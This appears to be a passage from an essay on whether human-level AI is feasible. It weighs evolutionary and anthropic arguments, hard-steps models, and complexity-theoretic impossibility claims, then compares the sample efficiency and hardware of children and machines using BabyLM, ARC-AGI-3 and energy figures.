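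So the self-indication assumption rescues the evolutionary argument, but with almost no evidence about the world, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. It also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Some philosophers accept this. Anyone who doesn't has to look for evidence in the details of evolutionary history, just as the person in the example learned something by looking at the door.

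The most useful details of evolutionary history are those that intelligent observers were not bound to find. Suppose that echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and that the two figures are equally likely at first. People would exist with or without bats, so the existence of bats makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

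Nothing required octopuses to be clever, either. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have memory, signal to one another visually and use tools. Crows and their relatives, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

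Biologists call this convergent evolution, meaning that similar traits evolved independently in separate lineages. It is strong evidence against the idea that evolving a brain like a crow's from a simple nervous system takes extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom think it should also make us less confident that intelligence as a whole is hard to evolve, because that confidence is the sum of our confidence in each way it might be hard.

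The evidence still has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages and look very different, but they all use opsins, a family of proteins already present in the common ancestor. For AI, though, the hidden complexity of neurons now looks less worrying than it did in 2012, because artificial neural networks can do a great deal with units far simpler than neurons.

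No second species has independently reached human-level intelligence. One possible explanation is that a crow's brain works in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can beat every human at chess and be no use as a starting point for anything else. Another is that human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a crow's or an elephant's, but the first species to reach it takes over the niche and prevents others from doing the same. Observers would then usually find that no other species had reached their level.

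### The timing of evolution

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the age of the Earth to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. These times are surprisingly close, since biology determines the first and nuclear physics the second. Carter considered the average time intelligence would take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable forever. If that time were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. If the two were about equal, it would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that the average time is probably far longer, so most planets stop being habitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it usually appears late, as it did on Earth.

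On this account, evolution must have passed through one or more "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the whole time available. The economist Robin Hanson explained the statistics of such steps with an example. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone who tries this fails. In one successful attempt, the three longest picks took about 15, 17 and 19 minutes, so you couldn't tell from the times which lock was the 100-hour one. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about a quarter of an hour in successful attempts. The time left over at the end of these attempts is also about as long as a typical hard pick.

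The leftover time therefore limits the number of hard steps. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Since 1983, estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable have shrunk to roughly another billion years, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. Of the planets that complete all *n* steps in time, a fraction 0.8ⁿ finish that early. This fraction is an unremarkable 21% for seven steps, but about one in five billion for a hundred.

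Carter's reasoning weakens the evolutionary argument by suggesting that evolution was lucky, but the limit on the number of hard steps means that not every step can have depended on luck. Hard steps also tend to be spread across billions of years, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Luck was probably needed mostly for steps like the origin of life, which engineers don't have to repeat because they already have computers and electricity.

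However, the model would not detect some kinds of luck. Perhaps most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence, and that type then permanently occupies the niche. On the rare planets that avoided this, the timing of evolution would be ordinary.

### Were there any hard steps?

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no particular reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think the obvious reason is that the Earth could not have supported humans for most of its history. For about the first half of that history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the planet's history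 so far. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of the present level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and an open fire needs about 88%. So we would have arrived late even if every stage on the way to humans was likely once conditions allowed it.

Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to think these improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But other instances may have died out without a trace, or the first may have prevented the rest by filling the niches or changing the environment. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba had done something very similar about 100 million years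 ago. If the three known species of this kind had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would recognise their fossils as a separate case.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but don't claim to have refuted it. If they are right, Carter's argument from timing loses its force, which strengthens the evolutionary argument, because a shortage of oxygen wouldn't prevent engineers from building a computer.

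Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. In the basic model, the last of *n* hard steps happens on average at *nT*/(*n* + 1), where *T* is how long the planet is habitable. If *T* is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared four-fifths of the way through, the best fit is four steps. Watson then adds delays, totaling *D*, during which the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing, and the average becomes (*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, another response to the reassessment, finds that roughly three to nine steps explain most of the facts about timing, or fewer if delays took up some of the time.

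The disagreement that matters most for AI is about the last step, the emergence of humans. Watson counts it as unlikely, because there seems to be no basic reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues answer that tool use, problem-solving and most other ingredients of human intelligence exist in other animals, and that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" behind them. Watson has the better case. Pulling up the ladder would explain why no second technological species has appeared since we did, but not why none appeared in the hundreds of millions of years before us, when there was already enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that the remains of an industrial civilisation that old might be hard to recognise, but that isn't evidence that one existed.

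A hard last step in evolution would be a problem for engineers if the difficulty lay in the design of the brain. But the most obvious differences between humans and crows are language and abstract reasoning, and engineers have already built machines that can do a good deal of both.

Astronomers may be able to test the wider question. If the path to an oxygen-rich atmosphere has no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find one produced by life.

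### The cost of replaying evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on an estimate of how much computation would match natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons in the world. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption because most insects are smaller, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, giving 10²⁵. Early humans had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them, so they hardly affect the total.

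Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To simulate 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons in real time. The computing power needed also depends on how much detail each neuron needs. Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

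| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Realistic, with many separate compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a mistake, because their least computationally demanding model gives 10³⁴, a thousand times the figure they printed.

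The correction makes an already difficult simulation slightly harder. The most powerful supercomputer when the paper was written, Japan's K computer, managed about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, it would take about 120 years to get from 10¹⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP/s, and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴. Computers have improved a great deal since 2012, but by far less than a factor of 10¹⁸. These estimates also assume that simulating one planet would be enough. If intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of them before they succeeded.

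Engineers might need far less computation, however, because natural selection is a very wasteful way to look for intelligence. It favours intelligence only when that helps an animal leave descendants, and a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection on Earth went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations keep occurring. Populations also get stuck with designs that no small change can improve, whereas an engineer can notice this and try a different design.

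An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder. Testing a candidate might take much less computation than simulating every neuron in an animal for its whole life. The tests could also take place in a simple artificial world, although a sceptic might insist on a realistic one, which would take more computation. Natural selection didn't require a simulated world because it took place in the real one.

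Shulman and Bostrom couldn't reliably estimate the total saving, and thought it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A saving of 25 orders would reduce the 10³⁴ FLOP/s at the bottom of the range to 10⁹, which a cheap phone can do, but a saving of 5 would leave the task hopeless. They doubted that the saving would be enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. Forecasters later adopted calculations of this kind as one of their biological anchors, but an estimate this uncertain is very weak evidence that engineers can build AGI.

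The argument from problem difficulty doesn't require engineers to rerun evolution, so it still gives moderate support to the view that AGI is feasible. The record of AI research is now much better evidence of what engineers can do, and they made their recent progress without simulating evolution. Backpropagation lets them calculate how to improve a network, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance.

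### A proof that learning can't work?

Engineers train today's AI systems largely on what people have written, said or done. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no method of this kind can produce human-like or human-level AI in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program that, given a situation, behaves roughly as people do.

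They make the task as easy for her as they can. Her examples contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program has to fit in limited computer memory, but she knows that a suitable program exists, and it may even be fast.

The standard for success is also very low. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible actions would be human-like in each situation. A program that picked actions at random would be right 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding such a program. Both this chance and the program's margin over random choice must be at least 1/*nᵈ*, where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and *d* is some fixed number. Both can therefore shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly.

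van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem, and they prove it by contradiction. They start from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs of questions and yes-or-no answers, and the solver knows that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable. This means that the work grows so steeply with the size of the puzzle that no realistic computer could do it, on the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

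Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the puzzle's questions and answers as though they were situations and human behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. After repeating this several times, she would look at her best program. If it beat chance, she would know that a perfect program exists, and if it didn't, she would know that none does. She would have quickly solved a puzzle that nobody can solve quickly, so no such learning method exists.

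van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that the existence of brains shows human-like intelligence is possible. They assume that human thought is a form of computation and that some program can reproduce it, but they deny that anyone could find that program from examples of behaviour. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the brain's existence as proof that AGI is coming soon.

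This answer is weaker against the objection that evolution did find such a program. A defender of the proof could reply that evolution never had to match a set of examples of human behaviour, or that it was lucky, and the observation selection effect makes luck hard to exclude. Children are harder to reconcile with the proof. In every generation they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, though they begin with a brain that evolution has already shaped. This kind of head start is important to what is wrong with the proof.

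Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof isn't about human behaviour. The examples in Dr. Ingenia's task are supposed to come from people, but the examples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A learning method could therefore work very well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern for which a fast program exists, which computer scientists have known, at least roughly, since the 1980s.

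Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be flawed by replacing "human behaviour" in it with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable too, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning implies that no machine could learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Some problems are hard in general but easy in particular cases, and human behaviour is a particular case with a great deal of structure. For instance, people playing chess nearly always follow the rules.

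This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour that shows it to be as hard to learn as the puzzle. They would also have to address inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. A method with the right bias can succeed where a blind search would fail. The design of the networks that first mastered ImageNet suited natural images, and a child's inherited brain may suit human behaviour in the same way.

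Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and perhaps nobody will ever find the right biases for AGI. But language models already provide some evidence about how hard it is to learn from people. Predicting the next word from the text so far means predicting what a person did in a situation, and the models do this far better than chance.

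## Do people and AI systems learn from comparable data?

Language models became good at predicting people's words only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people seem to be much more sample-efficient than machines. If they are, the brain's success is weaker evidence about present methods than it first appears, because brains must be doing something those methods don't.

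### Words heard and words read

Frank (2023) gives a rough upper bound of a million words a month for the speech a child hears from the people around it. At that rate, a child would have heard about 156 million words by its thirteenth birthday.

| Learner | Language data |
|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 6 × 10⁷ words |
| Child of 13 | 1.6 × 10⁸ words |
| Adult of 20 | 2 × 10⁸ words |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 5 × 10¹¹ tokens |
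| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 10¹² tokens |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 3.6 × 10¹³ tokens |

A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so Qwen3's training data came to roughly 27 trillion words, or about 170,000 times what the thirteen-year-old has heard. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the ratio would be about 50,000. Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, so the newest models may have used more.

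These ratios exaggerate the difference in one respect, because the model learns a great deal that a thirteen-year-old doesn't, such as how to write in dozens of languages and explain tax law in all of them. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. Researchers have done this, but some people think words are the wrong thing to count.

### LeCun's four-year-old

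Yann LeCun argues that children get most of their data through their eyes. He gave one version of his arithmetic on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second, roughly 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex. That is about 50 times as much data as a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens receives, since at two bytes each those tokens total 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

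LeCun has since made a more modest claim in TNW's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, where he puts all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. The visual input works out at a little under 2 megabytes per second, less than a tenth of his earlier rate. The lower rate is easier to defend, since a commenter who checked the 2024 figures in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* found an estimate of 8.75 million bits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both. But the child's 50-fold lead over text has disappeared, because LeCun's estimate for vision fell about tenfold and his estimate for text rose fivefold.

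Bytes also measure how much data a channel carries, which can be very different from how much there is to learn from it. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 6 gigabytes at LeCun's lower rate and learns almost nothing from them. Text is repetitive too, but much less so. A good language model can compress English to about an eighth of its size, while ordinary software can shrink raw video a hundredfold or more. LeCun sees this redundancy as an advantage, because a system can learn how the world behaves only if some of what it sees predicts the rest. He has a point, but the difference in redundancy means that a byte of vision and a byte of text don't contain the same amount to learn, and nobody knows the ratio between them.

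Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour uses only about 10. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters per second, and each character of English carries about one bit of information because it is largely predictable from the ones before it. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for other skilled tasks, including solving a Rubik's cube. If a child learned at 10 bits per second through all 16,000 waking hours of the first four years, the total would be 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

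That estimate is probably too low. Zheng and Meister measured how fast people turn information into actions, but the visual system might learn from a lot of information that never affects what a person does next. The two calculations mainly show that estimates of a child's data can differ by a factor of a million, depending on what the researcher counts.

### Blind children and newborn chicks

Blind children develop intelligence without LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes of vision. He anticipated this objection at a Paris summit on AI, where he said that "for blind children, it's touch" (Brodsky, *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*). But the skin appears to send the brain less information than the eyes do, about a tenth as much according to a 1980s estimate by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann. Blind children may reach some early milestones late, but those without other disabilities typically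 learn to talk and reason as well as sighted children. Helen Keller, who lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words spelled into her hand and later earned a university degree.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* proposed adding blind and deafblind people to comparisons of human and AI training data, along with the images that leading AI models train on. Including these people lowers the human total and including the images raises the machine total, so both changes weaken LeCun's argument. They show that the volume of visual data can't explain why people learn so well. They don't refute his conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because blind people also learn by moving around and handling things.

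Vision also provides a more direct comparison, because both children and machines learn to recognise objects from images. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) estimates that a five-year-old has been awake for 99 million seconds and has moved its gaze to a new spot about 254 million times. Many of these glances show nearly the same thing, so the paper divides the total by between 3 and 24, which gives 10 to 85 million images. Children aged four to six recognised distorted pictures better than standard image-recognition networks. One large network in the comparison, BiT-M, trained on 14 million images 30 times each, for a total of 420 million. That is 5 to 40 times the estimate for the child, a far smaller gap than the one for words.

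Under some conditions, there may be no gap. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compared newly hatched chicks with vision transformers, a kind of neural network often said to need especially large amounts of data. The chicks grew up in chambers where they saw only one object, on a screen, and the networks trained on images of what a chick would see as it moved around such a chamber. Both learned to recognise the object from unfamiliar viewpoints, and the paper concludes that the networks need no more data than the chicks. The experiment matched the surroundings but not the number of images, which researchers have no agreed way to count. Still, it suggests that part of the supposed gap comes from training machines on unrelated photographs, while an animal sees the same thing from many angles as it moves around.

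### What could evolution have passed on?

Another reply to the word counts is that evolution shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts with random weights. On this view, a fair comparison would count evolution as earlier training.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees that animals owe much of their ability to evolution. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he points out that many of them do difficult things soon after birth, with little chance to learn. Spiders hunt, for example, and colts walk within hours. But he also calculated that the human genome is too small to specify a finished network. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four possible letters, so it holds two bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying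 one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, even if all of it were used to specify the brain's wiring.

The genome could instead carry rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" takes up very little space and can determine millions of connections. The genome could also specify how connections change with experience, what an infant finds rewarding or frightening, what it pays attention to, and when each part of the brain is most ready to learn. Zador suggested that the genome's limited capacity, or "genomic bottleneck", might even help, because a short set of rules can capture only patterns that are useful in many situations.

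Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by having a small artificial network generate the weights of a larger one. The method compressed some standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and without further training, the regenerated networks sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, compression also made the networks better at adapting to new tasks. These networks are tiny compared with a brain, but they show that a short description can encode a good deal of skill.

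Evolution therefore explains only part of the gap. It drew on an enormous number of animal lives, but the genome each child inherits would fit on a memory card, and hardly any of it can be the kind of knowledge a language model gets from text. Genes don't contain vocabulary, for example. The genome is more like the code engineers write to design and train a network than like the trained network itself. If people learn more from less because of what they inherit, they have probably inherited a better way of learning, which AI developers would like to understand.

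### Training models on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 rules, which set limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and add a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers supply suitable text, and their 100-million-word collection for 2025 included transcripts of speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

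The main test of grammar, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results of the challenge and related experiments. The best model in the review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 90% of the time, and a group's majority answer is right 96% of the time.

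Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama that had trained on vastly more text. Models evidently don't need trillions of words to learn most of a language's grammar.

However, the small models fail at some things children do easily. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can sing?", a mistake children hardly ever make. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on under 100 million words barely beat chance on such questions, and that adding more words within that limit didn't help. Children have mastered most adult grammar by age five, after about 50 million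 words.

The models also scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, and did much worse than children at working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They also did not acquire in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in a prompt without any change to the model's weights. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to use prompts in place of some extra training, but found that the models had seen too little data. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

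The comparison with children is only approximate. The models may go through the text up to ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. The models also get no pictures, gestures or answers to questions. Bazin and colleagues found that speech addressed to children did not consistently help the models more than encyclopedia articles did, although it ought to if models learned as children do. They conclude that the models and children learn in different ways. They also reject the claim that language models have shown people need no inborn knowledge of grammar, but they don't think the models have shown that people do need it.

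Scores from the 2026 round haven't changed this picture. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on the leaderboard on 6 May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry in the multilingual track that was in first place when it was submitted. It averaged 52.4 across all the track's tests, against 45.9 for the organisers' model.

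Edman and Fraser got most of their improvement by preparing the text better. They joined short fragments into longer passages, then used an existing language model to cut filler such as "uh" and "you know", shorten the passages and translate them into the other two languages. This makes good use of a limited number of words, but it relies on a model trained on trillions of tokens, and children have no such help with what their parents say. The result shows that data quality matters a great deal, but it gives little evidence of how efficiently a system could learn from the original text.

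### One child's view

Other researchers have recorded what children see and hear. Their main source is SAYCam, a collection of videos from head cameras that three young children wore for a few hours a week. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) trained networks on these recordings without labels, and the networks learned to represent everyday categories of object. The footage, recorded over two years, amounted to only about a week of visual experience, roughly a hundredth of what a child of two and a half has seen. The best networks also depended on artificially altered images, for example with the colours distorted or removed.

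In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from one of the children, paired with transcripts of what people said. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking life. Scientific American reported that the model learned to match words to images, a task that some theorists thought required inborn assumptions about what words mean. Given a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

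The model did much worse with pictures from elsewhere. On images of objects against a white background, it got about 35% right, again with four choices. It learned mostly names for visible things, and it couldn't form a sentence or hold a conversation. Because it was given transcripts, it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. It could only watch, whereas the child chose where to look, picked things up and dropped them to see what would happen.

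### Sutskever and Karpathy

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks people and models differ in more than the data they learn from. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever thinks the second student will probably have the better career, and that models resemble the first, but with even more practice.

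Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well. He thought it explained much less about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and he took people's ability to learn these as a sign that they have a better method of learning. The argument is strong for programming in particular. People may still be reusing older inherited abilities, such as language and planning, but any ability that works so well on problems it never evolved for is close to what Sutskever means by a better method.

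Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, told Patel a month earlier that AI developers are building "ghosts" and not animals. Animals inherit much of their ability through evolution, and a zebra, for example, can run soon after birth. A language model instead gets a practical starting point by imitating documents that people put on the internet, a process Karpathy called "crappy evolution". He suspected that models memorise too much, and that people's poor memories force them to look for general patterns.

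Sutskever's view implies that models are behind people on a single scale, while Karpathy's implies that they differ in kind from people and might be worse in some ways and better in others. Evidence from 2026 fits Karpathy's view better, because models have started to beat people at one kind of fast learning.

### Learning a new game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based video games that come without instructions, so players have to experiment to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it to test whether AI systems can acquire new skills as efficiently as humans, which is how it defines AGI. It measures efficiency by counting actions, because a player who completes a level in fewer actions has needed less experience of the game.

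When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features. The standard software lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit.

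The choice of software matters because a model that keeps forgetting its reasoning has to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI had found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, learned much better during a game once it could remember its past thoughts (OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the two models on the standard software, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a large improvement in a short time. Some news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored using the alternative software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the alternative software by December.

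ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI systems. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished. In a run with the alternative software and the most reasoning allowed, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median represents ordinary players fairly, but it is not a very demanding standard. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best human on each level, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it switched to the median so that one lucky run wouldn't set the standard. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

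Even so, Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than most people needed. Anyone who says that AI systems can't learn quickly now has to say what kind of learning they mean. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of data before it played, and its weights didn't change during the games. The human players also had a lifetime of experience, though it included far fewer words than Astra's training data. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much additional experience a player needs to learn a new game, but not how much the player needed to become such a good learner.

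BabyLM's small models never acquired in-context learning, which Astra relies on to learn a game, because that ability appears only after billions of tokens. Present methods can therefore produce a fast learner, but through a very slow learning process, whereas a child becomes one within a few years.

### What the gap does to the argument from the brain

The data gap weakens the argument that, because AI systems and brains are both neural networks that learn, enough training will make AI systems as intelligent as people. Human intelligence is evidence that the brain's way of learning works with the data that children get. AI systems learn in a different way that needs something like 100,000 times as many words, and the brain's example doesn't show that this way will eventually produce human-level intelligence.

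An AI system that learns less efficiently than people may still reach human-level ability if it has enough data. Language models have already overtaken people in breadth of knowledge this way. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check a model's answers automatically, so developers can generate almost unlimited practice. Poor sample efficiency is a more serious handicap where examples are rare or slow to collect. Developers cannot gather training data by running a company for a decade thousands of times, and a new employee has to learn the habits of a particular office from a few weeks of mistakes.

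The gap also makes the brain an existence proof that learning from far less data is possible. Children learn a language and a great deal of common sense from about 10⁸ words, with the help of a body, patient adults and at most 750 megabytes of genetic information. Sutskever called people's ability proof that better generalisation is possible. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will stall permanently when developers run out of text, but it doesn't show how or when AI could learn as efficiently as people. It also doesn't show that AI could learn everything today's models know from 100,000 times less data, because a system would still have to read about law, chemistry and Portuguese to know as much about them as those models do.

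Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI system could arrive at general relativity from what people knew by 1910. This is partly a test of sample efficiency. Far less text survives from before 1910 than today's leading models train on, so the system would have to learn more from each page.

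## Does it matter that brains and computers are different hardware?

Brains learn from little data and run on little power. A brain consists of slow, branching cells that signal mostly with chemicals, while a computer consists of fast, nearly identical switches. People cite these differences to argue both that machines will never match brains and that machines will soon surpass them.

Hardware could affect the resources intelligence requires, which methods of producing it work, or how much intelligence a machine can ever have. Each of these claims needs different evidence. For instance, a brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that computers are an inefficient way to produce intelligence, but not that there is any task they can't do.

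### Energy, speed and memory

| | Human brain | Digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | up to 700 watts for one AI chip (Nvidia's H100); about a billion watts for the largest AI data centres |
| Rate of operation | a neuron usually fires at most a few hundred times a second | a chip's clock ticks one to two billion times a second |
| Speed of signals | up to about 120 metres per second | over 100 million metres per second |
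| Where memory sits | in the same connections that process signals | mostly in separate memory, from which processors fetch it |

The largest data centres use as much power as 50 million brains, but they answer requests from huge numbers of people and train new models. Comparing single tasks is fairer. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and few people could write a page of decent prose in that time. Harder requests, on which a model may work for hours, use far more energy.

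The brain has a clearer advantage in learning. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took roughly 1,300 megawatt-hours, about 370 times what a brain uses in its first twenty years, and newer models take much more. But GPT-3 had to be trained only once. If a million people use it, each person's share of the training energy is less than a brain uses in three days. So hardware does affect energy use, though how much depends on the task and on how many people share the result.

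Neurons are so slow that the brain must do many things at once. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people can recognise a picture in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neurons to fire one after another. No ordinary program of the time could recognise anything in a hundred steps. The brain can because billions of neurons work in parallel. Engineers have copied this in large neural networks, which do billions of multiplications at once but pass signals through only about a hundred layers.

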